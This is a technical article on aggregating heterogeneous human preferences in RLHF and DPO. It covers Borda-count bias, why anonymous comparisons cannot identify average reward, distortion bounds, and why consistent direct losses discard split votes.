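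Pooled preferences can even form a cycle. If three equal groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and each person always chooses the response they rank higher, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by about two to one. No single reward fits this pattern. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, 2026) splits the excess loss of a reward model into two parts. A richer internal representation of the responses reduces the part caused by failing to tell them apart, but increases the part caused by conflicting comparisons, because the model can now distinguish more responses that no score can rank consistently.

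### The case for average reward, and against it

Shirali and colleagues argue that the target must be a weighted sum of the types' rewards. As with a single shared reward, adding a constant to one type's rewards leaves its comparisons unchanged. Let *f* be a rule that combines the types' rewards for a response, written as a vector $\mathbf r$, into one number. The optimal policy depends on differences in *f* between responses. If it is to be the same for every set of rewards that fits the data, then for any vector of constants $\mathbf c$,

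$$f(\mathbf r_A+\mathbf c)-f(\mathbf r_B+\mathbf c)=f(\mathbf r_A)-f(\mathbf r_B).$$

Choosing $\mathbf c=-\mathbf r_B$ gives $f(\mathbf r_A-\mathbf r_B)-f(\mathbf 0)=f(\mathbf r_A)-f(\mathbf r_B)$. Apart from the constant $f(\mathbf 0)$, *f* is therefore additive, and a continuous additive function is linear. So *f* is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. (Shirali and colleagues require only that the order of the responses stay the same. Strictly, that also allows any increasing function of a weighted sum, which ranks responses identically.)

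Maximising the lowest reward and maximising the product of the rewards are two well-known alternatives, and both fail this test. Suppose there are two equally common types of people. The first type gives A a reward of 3 and B a reward of 2, while the second gives A 1 and B 1.6. Both rules choose B. Adding 5 to both of the second type's rewards changes nobody's choices, but both rules now choose A. The average reward favours A by 0.2 both before and after the change.

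The argument does not determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues weight everyone equally because they argue that any other choice needs a strong justification. *The Sign Estimator* appeals to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a weighted sum from axioms about rational choice under uncertainty. That theorem does not require equal weights either.

The average is open to reasonable objections. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both have the same average, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. Comparisons cannot locate a common zero point, but this limit of the data does not show that equality is unimportant. Shirali and colleagues themselves call the choice of target a social and policy question,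 and accept that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

The scale of rewards is also a problem, because a large reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model means only that a person chooses consistently. An annotator who cares strongly but reads carelessly looks the same as one who hardly cares, and so has little influence on the average. Liu and colleagues note that annotators differ in how closely their choices follow their rewards, but leave open whether the target should be an average, a subgroup's reward, a personalised reward or some robust compromise.

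### What pooled training learns

Whatever the right target is, pooled DPO and pooled reward models rank responses by something else. Take one prompt, and suppose the sampler draws both responses in each pair independently from a distribution *D*. Let *s(y)* be the induced reward of response *y*, or its score under a reward model, and let *s* be free to take any value for each response. With unlimited labels the loss is

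$$-\,\mathbb E_{y,z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\log\sigma\big(s(y)-s(z)\big)\big].$$

Setting its derivative with respect to *s(y)* to zero gives

$$\mathbb E_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(s(y)-s(z)\big)\big]=\mathbb E_{z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count of *y*, the probability that a random person prefers it to an alternative drawn from *D*. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of *s(y)* for every response, so one response scores higher than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for reward models in RLHF, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to DPO. The equation is much older. Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who derived it for data that follow a single Bradley-Terry model.

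The result depends on the scores being unrestricted. Halpern and colleagues report that if scores have to be a weighted sum of fixed features, training can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less. The result also depends on training with individual labels. Some developers replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before training, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majorities they win instead.

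If everyone shares one reward function, Borda count and reward rank responses identically. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking also matches the ranking by average reward when people's deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across responses, under a mild further condition. They also prove that the two rankings can differ even when the majority favours the response with the higher average reward in every pair.

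Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of three lengths. The three types are equally common, and so are the three lengths in the data.

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average reward | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.9% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.2% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.9% |

Medium length has the lowest average reward and no type strongly favours it, but it has the highest Borda count. Its lead is tiny, and pooled training does more harm by treating the three lengths as almost equal than by ranking medium first. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that uses each length equally often, the optimal policy for average reward writes a medium summary 1.8% of the time, while DPO writes one 36% of the time.

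Not everyone would call this a mistake. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over intense support, and medium length is the only option that no type ranks last. Critics usually object that such a rule rewards bland answers.

It is harder to defend the dependence on sampling. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types have the following rewards.

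| Response | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

B narrowly beats A in direct comparisons, but A beats C more often (57%) than B does (52%). If A and B are equally common in the data, raising C's share from 0.02 to 0.04 changes the winner from B to A, with the switch at about 0.037. This happens even though nobody's preferences have changed and C is the worst response on average.

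The Borda counts of A and B are within 0.1 percentage points of each other in both cases, but the gap can be larger. If C is instead worth 2 to both types, and all three responses are equally common, A leads B by 62% to 55%. Without C in the data, B would lead. Adding paraphrases of C has much the same effect as sampling C more often. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but someone has to decide how to measure similarity.

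Which response wins also depends on how decisively people choose. With equal sampling, A wins under the original rewards, but B wins if everyone's reward gaps are halved, even though halving them cannot change which response has the higher average reward. Shirali and colleagues find similar reversals in preferences estimated from opinion surveys.

### How strong preferences lose influence

Suppose 70% of people gain 1 from an option and the other 30% lose 9, compared with an alternative worth zero to everyone. The average reward of the option is $0.7-2.7=-2$. But the share of pooled choices in its favour is

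$$0.7\,\sigma(1)+0.3\,\sigma(-9)\approx0.512.$$

Pooled training therefore learns a reward of about +0.05 for the option. Raising the loss from 9 to a million would lower the share by less than 0.01 percentage points. *The Sign Estimator* uses an example of this form to show that the loss to the population can be arbitrarily large.

A person's influence on the pooled share is $\sigma(\text{gap})-\tfrac12$, where the gap is the person's gain from the option. The influence is 0.23 for someone who gains 1 and −0.50 for someone who loses 9. Feeling nine times as strongly therefore gives a person only 2.2 times as much influence, and the larger group wins because its combined influence is 0.162, compared with 0.150 for the smaller group.

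Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the few who need the money. Conversely, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a system that gives full weight to the most extreme preferences may cater to extremists.

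*The Sign Estimator* derives a more general formula. Suppose a response has a vector of features, and a person of type *u* values it at the weighted sum of those features with weights $\theta_u$. Let *X* be the difference between the features of two responses, and suppose it is normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The weights $\hat\theta$ that pooled training learns then satisfy

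$$\mathbb E\big[\sigma(X^\top\hat\theta)\,X\big]=\sum_u p_u\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma(X^\top\theta_u)\,X\big].$$

For normal *X*, integration by parts gives $\mathbb E[\sigma(X^\top\theta)X]=\mathbb E[\sigma'(X^\top\theta)]\,\Sigma\theta$. Applying this to both sides and cancelling $\Sigma$ leaves

$$\hat\theta\;\propto\;\sum_u p_u\,w_u\,\theta_u,\qquad w_u=\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(X^\top\theta_u)\big].$$

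Recovering the average reward would require every $w_u$ to be equal. But $\sigma'=\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is the variance of a person's answer, so people whose answers are closest to coin flips get the most weight. The weight is about 0.207 for a person whose reward gaps have a standard deviation of 1, and about 0.039 if the standard deviation is 10.

Pooled training caps the influence of people with very strong preferences but does not remove it. As their preferences get stronger, their weight $w_u$ falls to zero in inverse proportion to the strength of those preferences, so the product $w_u\theta_u$ levels off at a fixed size. In this example, the person with the larger gaps has about 1.9 times as much influence as the other, and even stronger preferences would add very little. *The Sign Estimator* therefore overstates the effect when it concludes that such people are ignored in the limit.

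This could also lead annotators to exaggerate their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that an annotator always gains influence by reporting a stronger preference than they hold. With binary labels, that would mean choosing a favourite every time instead of sometimes choosing the other option. The cap limits how much influence an annotator can gain this way.

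### Why anonymous comparisons cannot identify the average

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method, whatever its loss, can correct the weights using anonymous comparisons alone. Suppose an algorithm could correctly rank two responses by average reward with probability at least $\tfrac12+\epsilon$, for some fixed $\epsilon>0$, given enough labels, where the number needed may depend on the average rewards.

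Take any population in which A has the higher average reward, and choose a number $\gamma>1$. Multiply everyone's rewards by $\gamma$, then dilute the population with people who are indifferent, until the original members make up a share of only $1/\gamma$. If $\Delta$ is a person's original reward gap between A and B, the new average gap is

$$\frac1\gamma\,\mathbb E[\gamma\Delta]+\Big(1-\frac1\gamma\Big)\cdot0=\mathbb E[\Delta],$$

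the same as before. The pooled probability becomes

$$P_\gamma(A\succ B)=\frac12+\frac1\gamma\Big(\mathbb E\big[\sigma(\gamma\Delta)\big]-\frac12\Big),$$

which lies within $1/(2\gamma)$ of one half.

Because the average is unchanged, the number of labels the algorithm needs is the same for every $\gamma$. But as $\gamma$ grows, those labels become indistinguishable from coin flips. The algorithm must therefore choose A with probability at least $\tfrac12+\epsilon$ when its data are coin flips. The same reasoning, applied to a population that favours B, shows that it must choose B with probability at least $\tfrac12+\epsilon$ on the same coin flips. The two probabilities would add to more than one, so no such algorithm exists. With *m* responses, the argument applies to each of the *m*! possible rankings.

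For the earlier example with $\gamma=1{,}000$, the construction gives a population in which 0.07% of people gain 1,000, 0.03% lose 9,000 and the rest are indifferent. The average is still −2, but the option wins 50.02% of comparisons.

A large enough sample would distinguish 50.02% from 50%, but it would not show whether people gain or lose on average, because the option would win the same share if everyone gained 0.0008 from it. Likewise, in the undiluted example, a population in which everyone gains 0.047 would produce the same 51.2% as the population that loses 2 on average. More labels measure the share more precisely, but they don't distinguish between these two populations. In the population that loses 2 on average, extra labels even make the decision worse, as they did for the pooled estimator earlier, because they make the wrong choice more certain.

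This happens because the logistic function is curved. Halpern and colleagues point out that such pairs of populations exist whenever choice probabilities are not linear in the reward gap. If they were linear, we could read the average directly from the pooled share.

Knowing which labels came from the same person helps. Suppose each person answers the same question twice, independently. The two answers agree about 50% of the time if everyone gains 0.047, but about 72% of the time if 70% gain 1 and 30% lose 9. Halpern and colleagues review results showing that two comparisons per person, or a choice of the best of three responses, can identify the whole distribution of preferences under certain structural assumptions. The time a person takes to choose may also indicate how strong their preference is. The average also becomes identifiable if every type labels every pair.

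### How much average reward can be lost

The impossibility proof relies on rewards of unlimited size. *Distortion of AI Alignment* instead limits everyone's rewards to between 0 and 1, and gives a person a probability of $\sigma(\kappa(r(A)-r(B)))$ of preferring A, where $\kappa$ measures how decisively people choose. The distortion of a method is the highest average reward that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average reward that the method achieves, in the worst possible population. With unlimited comparisons but only one from each person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

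$$d(\kappa)=\frac\kappa2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

when there are many responses. If people choose a response worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34. Even the best method can then guarantee only 43% of the achievable average.

The proof uses an example with one good response among many others. About 2.3% of people value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 97.7% value it at 0 and everything else at 0.01. With these shares, every pair of responses splits evenly, so the data are again coin flips and no method can find the good response, even though its average value is 2.34 times that of any other. This factor arises because the logistic function flattens as the reward gap grows. A small gap changes the choice probability by $\kappa/4=1.15$ per unit of reward, which is 2.34 times the change of 0.49 produced by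 a gap of 1.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit exactly. It looks for a policy $\pi$ that wins at least half of pooled comparisons against every other permitted policy. That includes the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest average reward. Writing *U* for average reward and applying the two slopes gives

$$0\le\frac\kappa4\,U(\pi)-\Big(\sigma(\kappa)-\frac12\Big)U(\pi^*),$$

and rearranging gives $U(\pi^*)/U(\pi)\le d(\kappa)$.

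DPO and two-stage training have weaker guarantees. Without a limit on the KL divergence, they choose the response with the highest Borda count, and their distortion at $\kappa=4.6$ is between about 3.1 and 5.5. With such a limit, their distortion can grow exponentially in $\kappa$. In the example that shows this, A and B are mostly compared with a third response, C, which the reference policy hardly ever gives, so the KL limit forces the final policy to choose between A and B. Most people value C at 1, A at $1/\kappa$ and B at 0, but a small minority values only B. That minority lifts B's win rate against C above A's, so training favors B even though A has the higher average reward. If the sampler does not draw the two responses in a pair independently, the distortion has no upper bound.

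This is severe, but it depends on unusual conditions. At $\kappa=10$, the average reward of A in the construction is about 220 times that of B, but at $\kappa=4.6$ it is only about twice that of B. The data must also come from a distribution very different from the reference policy. It is still unknown whether exponential distortion can occur when the two match.

Noisier choices reduce the worst-case distortion because they reveal more about how strongly people feel. At $\kappa=1$ the limit is only 1.08. But each label then carries less information, and the sampling error in the guarantee for Nash learning is proportional to $1/\kappa$ with other factors held constant. Matching the error at $\kappa=4.6$ would take about 21 times as many labels at $\kappa=1$.

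Agreement between people reduces the loss much more directly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let *R* be the average amount people lose when everyone gets the best single policy instead of their own favourite response. For any policy that no permitted rival beats in pooled comparisons,

$$U(\pi)\ge U(\pi^*)-\big(d(\kappa)-1\big)R.$$

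With $\kappa=4.6$ and *R* = 0.05, the policy is therefore within 0.07 of the best average. If almost everyone has the same favourite and the KL limit allows the policy to choose it, the gap is almost zero.

People often agree more within a group than across the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues therefore train one policy that takes a user's group memberships as input, and prove that it satisfies both bounds for every group at once, apart from sampling error. The groups may overlap, and the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups need proportionally more. They tested the method on human ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person and measuring average reward on held-out ratings. The distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

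## The theorem that a consistent direct loss must discard disagreement

Average reward becomes identifiable when every user type labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues ask whether a direct method can learn the policy optimal for average reward in this setting. They assume *m* equally common types, and one person of each type labels every pair, so each pair has *m* votes instead of one. They find a direct loss that is consistent for this policy, but it ignores every pair on which the types disagree. They also prove that any consistent loss of the same general form must ignore those pairs.

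### The agreement-only loss

Let $d_u = r(A;u)-r(B;u)$ be the reward difference for type *u*, and let $\bar d$ be the mean of these differences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, type *u* chooses A with probability $e^{d_u}/(1+e^{d_u})$ and B with probability $1/(1+e^{d_u})$. The votes are independent, so

$$P(\text{all choose }A)=\frac{e^{d_1+\dots+d_m}}{\prod_u(1+e^{d_u})},\qquad P(\text{all choose }B)=\frac{1}{\prod_u(1+e^{d_u})}.$$

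The two probabilities have the same denominator, so their ratio is $e^{m\bar d}$. A unanimous vote therefore favours A with probability $\sigma(m\bar d)$, which depends on the types only through their average.

The policy optimal for average reward has an induced reward difference *h* equal to $\bar d$. Replacing $\bar d$ with *h*, as in the derivation of DPO, gives the agreement-only loss:

$$\mathcal L(\pi)=-\sum_{\text{all chose }A}\log\sigma(mh)\;-\sum_{\text{all chose }B}\log\sigma(-mh).$$

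Pairs with a split vote add nothing to the loss. Since *h* is proportional to $\beta$, the loss is ordinary DPO on the unanimous pairs with $\beta$ multiplied by *m*. With three types, for example, a developer would use $\beta = 0.3$ in the loss instead of 0.1. Without the factor *m*, *h* would converge to $m\bar d$ and overstate every reward difference.

Suppose one type prefers A by 4 and two other types prefer B by 1.5 each. The average favours A by 0.33, but only 45% of all votes go to A, so pooled DPO ranks B first. If the three types vote on this pair many times, all three choose A in 3.3% of rounds and all three choose B in 1.2%. Among these unanimous rounds, the odds of A over B are *e* to 1, and a third of the log-odds is 0.33, the correct average. Keeping only unanimous rounds works because the first type's strong preference for A makes it very unlikely to join a unanimous vote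 for B.

However, unanimous votes are rare here. It takes 11 of them for the majority to favour A with 95% probability, and collecting 11 takes about 250 rounds, or 740 votes.

### What the theorem states

The theorem (Theorem 6.2 in the paper) rests on these assumptions:

- There are more than three types, all equally common, and each type casts one vote on every pair.
- Each type follows the Bradley-Terry model.
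- The loss is an average of separate terms, one per pair. Each term depends on the votes, and it depends on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give those responses.
- Minimising the loss is consistent for the policy optimal for average reward, whatever the types' reward functions are.

Under the theorem, the loss term for a pair with a split vote has the same value for every policy. Such a pair contributes no gradient, so removing it from the dataset would not change training. The proof also assumes that the policy can be any distribution and that the loss is differentiable in *h*.

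The proof and the condition on the number of types are the same in the February 2025 draft and the later full version. In the abstract published at NeurIPS 2025, Shirali and colleagues conclude that "no sample-efficient consistent direct loss exists" in this setting. That claim is stronger than the theorem, which concerns which pairs a loss uses, not accuracy.

### The published proof

The proof first shows that the loss can depend on the policy only through *h*. This is immediate when a prompt has only two possible responses, because their probabilities sum to one. With more responses, changing the rewards of the others changes the total probability the optimal policy gives to A and B, but it does not change the votes on A and B. Shirali and colleagues conclude that the loss need not depend on this total.

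Write *W* for the set of types that choose A, and $\ell_W(h)$ for the loss on a pair with that pattern of votes. With unlimited data, the average loss must have its minimum at $h=\bar d$, so its expected slope there must be zero:

$$\sum_W P(W)\,\ell_W'(\bar d)=0.$$

Many different populations have the same $\bar d$ but produce different vote probabilities. A consistent loss must satisfy this equation for all of them with the same slopes, and the rest of the proof uses populations that force the slopes to be zero.

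Take a split pattern that stays split if one particular type *v* changes its vote. Choose a population in which every other type is almost certain to vote as in the pattern, and in which the reward differences of those other types cancel. With four types, these could be +20, −10 and −10. Then $m\bar d=d_v$, and practically all the probability falls on two patterns, one in which *v* chooses A and one in which *v* chooses B. The equation becomes

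$$\sigma(d_v)\,\ell'_{\text{with }v}+\sigma(-d_v)\,\ell'_{\text{without }v}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ell'_{\text{without }v}=-e^{m\bar d}\,\ell'_{\text{with }v}.$$

Changing one vote from A to B therefore reverses the sign of the slope and multiplies its size by $e^{m\bar d}$. (The condition printed in the paper for the cancellation fails when the other types divide unequally between A and B. Requiring their reward differences to sum to zero repairs the step.)

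Now leave two types uncertain, with probabilities *p* and *q* of choosing A, and again make the others almost certain and let their differences cancel. Let *s* be the slope when the first of the two chooses B and the second chooses A. By the rule for changing one vote, the slope is also *s* when both switch, $-e^{-m\bar d}s$ when both choose A, and $-e^{m\bar d}s$ when both choose B. Here $e^{m\bar d}=\frac{pq}{(1-p)(1-q)}$, so the expected slope is

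$$s\big[(1-p)q+p(1-q)-(1-p)(1-q)-pq\big]=-s(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

This must be zero. For any $\bar d$, there are suitable values of *p* and *q* other than one half, so *s* must be zero. The argument requires four types because it needs at least one other type on each side to keep all four patterns split.

### A shorter argument that covers two types

The following argument is not in the paper and does not come from another source. It uses the same equation for the expected slope but also covers two or three types. The probability of a pattern is

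$$P(W)=\frac{\exp\big(\sum_{u\in W}d_u\big)}{\prod_u(1+e^{d_u})}.$$

The denominator is the same for every pattern, so it drops out of the equation. With two types, write $d_1=\bar d+t$ and $d_2=\bar d-t$. Letters in the subscripts give the two votes in order:

$$\ell'_{AB}\,e^{\bar d}e^{t}+\ell'_{BA}\,e^{\bar d}e^{-t}+\big(\ell'_{AA}\,e^{2\bar d}+\ell'_{BB}\big)=0.$$

Changing *t* leaves the mean and all four slopes the same, so the equation must hold for every *t*. But a growing exponential, a shrinking exponential and a constant cannot cancel for every *t* unless all three coefficients are zero. Both split patterns therefore have zero slope. The unanimous patterns can have nonzero slopes, because both contribute to the constant term, where their contributions can cancel.

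The same reasoning works for more types. With three types, changing the reward differences by *t*, 2*t* and −3*t* leaves their sum unchanged. The exponents of the six split patterns then change at rates of 1, 2, 3, −1, −2 and −3 per unit of *t*, while those of both unanimous patterns stay constant. Exponentials with distinct rates are linearly independent, so each split pattern must have a coefficient of zero. A suitable direction exists for any number of types, because the two unanimous patterns are the only pair whose exponents change at the same rate in every direction that preserves the sum.

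The theorem therefore holds for as few as two types, so it covers the paper's experiments, which use three types and fall outside the published statement. Limiting the size of the rewards does not avoid the theorem either, because the exponentials are linearly independent on any interval of *t*, however short. The published proof, by contrast, needs voters who are almost certain.

The argument also determines the form of every consistent loss. The remaining condition is $\ell'_{\text{all }B}=-e^{m\bar d}\,\ell'_{\text{all }A}$. If $n_A$ unanimous votes favour A and $n_B$ favour B, and the policy is unrestricted, any loss that satisfies this condition gives the same estimate for the pair:

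$$\hat h=\frac1m\log\frac{n_A}{n_B}.$$

Shirali and colleagues give a second consistent loss, which leads to the same estimate. When pairs share a network's parameters, consistent losses can differ in how they weight the unanimous pairs, but none can use the split ones.

The theorem shows that a loss that uses split votes cannot be exactly consistent, but its bias can be small. If the types' reward differences are 0.5, 0 and −0.2, the pooled estimate converges to 0.097, close to the true mean of 0.1. If the differences are ten times as large, the estimate converges to 0.15, while the true mean is 1.

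### The cost in data

If every type is indifferent between A and B, each pattern of votes has probability $2^{-m}$. Two of the patterns are unanimous, so a share $2^{1-m}$ of the pairs survives.

This share overstates the loss of information when there are few types. Suppose the types vote on the same pair *n* times. The unanimous votes estimate $m\bar d$ with a variance of about $4/(n2^{1-m})$, and dividing the estimate by *m* divides the variance by $m^2$. The alternative is to estimate each type's difference separately and average the results, which has a variance of $4/(mn)$. The information in the agreement-only estimate, relative to the separate fits, is therefore

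$$\frac{4/(mn)}{4/(m^2n2^{1-m})}=m\,2^{1-m}.$$

| Types | Pairs kept | Relative information | Votes needed for equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 | same number |
| 3 | 25% | 0.75 | 1.3 times as many |
| 5 | 6% | 0.31 | 3.2 times as many |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.02 | 51 times as many |

With two indifferent types, discarding half the pairs costs nothing. With ten, the loss is hardly practical.

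Disagreement further reduces the number of surviving pairs. If three types have differences of +3, 0 and −3, only about 4.5% of pairs survive. But the relative information falls only from 0.75 to 0.55, because the separate fits also become less accurate when people of one type almost always make the same choice. If all three types prefer A by 1, 41% of pairs survive, but the relative information is only 0.28 because 95% of the unanimous votes favour A, so each one adds little information. The share of pairs discarded is therefore a poor measure of how much information is lost.

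The comparison with pooled DPO depends on how biased the pooled estimate is. Suppose one type prefers A by 2 and two types prefer B by 0.5 each. The true mean is 0.33, the pooled estimate converges to 0.18, and all three types agree in 17% of rounds of votes. The large-sample variances imply that the agreement-only estimate has the smaller mean squared error once there are about 100 rounds. If each round concerns a different pair, the comparison depends on how much the network can learn about one pair from the others.

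Discarding split votes also changes how much weight each pair gets in training. A pair with differences of +3, 0 and −3 is kept about a fifth as often as one on which everyone is indifferent. If the network cannot represent the optimal policy exactly, the agreement-only loss therefore fits uncontroversial pairs more closely and controversial ones less closely.

### Whether the discarded pairs contain useful information

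For a fixed population, a fixed share of the votes is unanimous, so the error of the agreement-only estimate still falls like $1/\sqrt n$. The theorem gives no lower bound on the error of other methods, and it does not show that the discarded pairs would have helped.

Economists have long used a similar estimator, the fixed-effects logit model, for repeated yes-or-no choices. Each person has an unknown baseline tendency to answer yes, and the aim is to estimate how much another factor affects the answers. Maximising a conditional likelihood removes the baselines. With two answers per person, the estimate uses only the people who answered yes once and no once.

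With two user types, the agreement-only loss is exactly this estimator. Each pair of responses corresponds to a person, and a "yes" is recorded when the first type chooses A or the second type chooses B. The person's baseline is half the difference between the two types' reward differences, and one yes and one no means that the types agreed.

*On the Existence of Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimates* (2020) notes that the conditional estimator is consistent, as Andersen showed in 1970, but does not use all the variation in the data. In a small sample, the estimate may not exist. For the agreement-only loss, this happens when every unanimous vote on a pair is for the same response. Still, *Identification and Estimation of Average Causal Effects in Fixed Effects Logit Models* (2021), citing work by Hahn, states that the estimator's large-sample variance equals the semiparametric efficiency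 bound. Roughly, no well-behaved estimator can achieve a lower variance in large samples without assuming something about the baselines.

For two types, split votes contain no extra information about the mean if the disagreement between types varies unpredictably from pair to pair. The linear-independence argument extends this result to more types. Split votes become useful when a method can learn from some pairs how the types will differ on others. Training a separate reward model for each type does this, but it is not a direct method.

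### Which assumption each alternative drops

The theorem requires one vote per type. If each type votes more than once, a consistent direct loss can use some results that contain disagreement. Suppose there are two types, and two people of each type vote. In one result, the first type votes A twice and the second splits. In another, the first type splits and the second votes B twice. The ratio of their probabilities is $e^{d_1+d_2}$, so a consistent direct loss can use both. With three indifferent types, a second vote from each reduces the share of pairs discarded from 75% to 28% and raises the information relative to separate fits with the same number of votes from 0.75 to 0.94.

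If each type casts one vote, the types must also be equally common. Otherwise, the two unanimous patterns no longer share a term in the equation for a fixed average reward. Every slope must then be zero, so no loss of this form is consistent, not even one that uses only unanimous votes. The number of votes from each type must be proportional to its share of the population. A 70–30 split would need seven votes from the larger type and three from the smaller, and in general the loss could use only unanimous votes of all ten.

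The Bradley-Terry assumption is harder to relax. *Moment Conditions for Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (2020) reports Chamberlain's result that, in fixed-effects models, regular estimation at the $1/\sqrt n$ rate is possible only with the logistic function. The agreement-only estimate is also sensitive to careless votes, because it relies on how rarely people vote against a strong preference. In the example with differences of 4, −1.5 and −1.5, accidentally reversing 5% of all votes reduces the estimated mean from 0.33 to 0.016.

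A loss can also use information beyond the votes and the two policies. For example, the approximate version of DPO that Shirali and colleagues propose includes an estimate of how much reward differences vary between types. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) changes the data instead, using rankings of three or more responses to identify hidden types of annotator. It then trains a mixture of language models, one for each type, and combines them into a single policy.

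*The Sign Estimator* uses all the anonymous pairwise votes, but it assumes that people's deviations from the average reward difference are symmetric around zero. The majority on each pair then prefers the response with the higher average reward, so minimising the number of wrongly ordered votes recovers the right order, but not the size of the reward differences, which the optimal policy also depends on. The population with differences of 4, −1.5 and −1.5 is not symmetric, and the method would choose B, the response with the lower average reward.

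## Estimators that trade some consistency, directness or speed

A developer who wants to learn from split votes has to drop one of the theorem's conditions. Some methods are slightly biased, and others converge more slowly, require training extra models or optimize a target other than average reward.

### Correcting DPO for disagreement

The corrected version of DPO that Shirali and colleagues propose keeps a single loss on the policy and accepts some bias. Let $d_u$ again be type *u*'s reward difference between A and B, with mean $\bar d$. A policy optimal for average reward has $h=\bar d$, so pooled DPO would need the share of people choosing A to be $\sigma(\bar d)$. The actual share is the mean of $\sigma(d_u)$. Expanding $\sigma$ around $\bar d$ gives

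$$\mathbb E_u[\sigma(d_u)]\approx\sigma(\bar d)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar d)\operatorname{Var}_u(d_u),$$

since the first-order term averages to zero. Corrected DPO therefore predicts the labels with

$$\sigma(h)+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V,$$

where *V* estimates the variance, and maximises the likelihood of the data under that prediction. The expansion implies $\alpha=1$, and $\alpha=0$ gives ordinary DPO. For positive *h*, $\sigma''$ is negative, so disagreement pulls the predicted share towards one half and the policy needs a larger *h* to match the data.

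Anonymous comparisons do not determine *V*. Suppose two equally common types choose A with probabilities $\tfrac23+\tau$ and $\tfrac23-\tau$, so the pooled share choosing A is two thirds for any $\tau$. With $\tau=0$, both types have a reward difference of 0.69 and the variance is zero. With $\tau=0.3$, the differences are 3.37 and −0.55, so the mean is 1.41 and the variance is 3.8. Any estimator that minimises an average of losses on single labels has the same problem, because with unlimited data the pooled share is the only feature of the population that affects its loss.

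Two comparisons from each person are enough to estimate how much choice probabilities vary between people, even if the comparisons concern different prompts. A network *J* learns the probability that one person picks the first response in both comparisons. Applied to the same pair twice, it gives $J_1=\mathbb E_u[\sigma(d_u)^2]$. Applied to a pair and its reverse, it gives $J_2=\mathbb E_u[\sigma(d_u)(1-\sigma(d_u))]$. Their sum is the pooled share choosing the first response, so the variance of the choice probabilities is $J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2$. Dividing this by $\sigma'(h)^2$ gives an approximate variance of the rewards. The network has to generalise to repeated questions, which may never occur in its training data.

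The paper does not analyse the remaining bias, but the formulas show where it comes from. When the pooled share *P* is close to one half and $\alpha=1$, the estimate converges to about

$$h\approx\frac{P-\frac12}{\frac14-\operatorname{Var}_u[\sigma(d_u)]}.$$

Because $\sigma'=\tfrac14-(\sigma-\tfrac12)^2$, the denominator is roughly the average slope of the types' choice curves. If the types lie symmetrically around their mean, a small $\bar d$ moves the share by about $\bar d$ times that slope, so the estimate is nearly right. For example, if half the population prefers A by 2 and half prefers B by 1.6, the true mean is 0.20, pooled DPO converges to 0.10, and corrected DPO converges to 0.20.

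When disagreement is lopsided, the correction can leave the order wrong. With the earlier differences of 4, −1.5 and −1.5, the true mean is 0.33, but pooled DPO converges to −0.20 and corrected DPO to −0.54. When training starts from the reference policy, the correction increases the size of the pooled estimate but does not change its sign. Raising $\alpha$ above about 1.8 would fix the order here, but it would also reverse the correct pooled order for a pair on which half the people prefer A by 3 and half prefer B by 2.9.

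### The sign estimator

The sign estimator minimises the number of misordered labels instead of the logistic loss. *The Sign Estimator* proves that this recovers the order of responses by average reward if tastes are symmetric.

Let *t* be the average reward difference between A and B, and let $\epsilon(y)$ be a random person's deviation from the average reward of *y*. The share choosing A is

$$g(t)=\mathbb E\big[\sigma\big(t+\epsilon(A)-\epsilon(B)\big)\big].$$

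Suppose $\epsilon(A)-\epsilon(B)$ has the same distribution as its negative. Since $\sigma(-s)=1-\sigma(s)$, we have $g(0)=1-g(0)$, so $g(0)=\tfrac12$. Because *g* is increasing, the share exceeds one half exactly when *t* is positive. The majority on every pair therefore prefers the response with the higher average reward, so ordering responses by average reward disagrees with the fewest labels.

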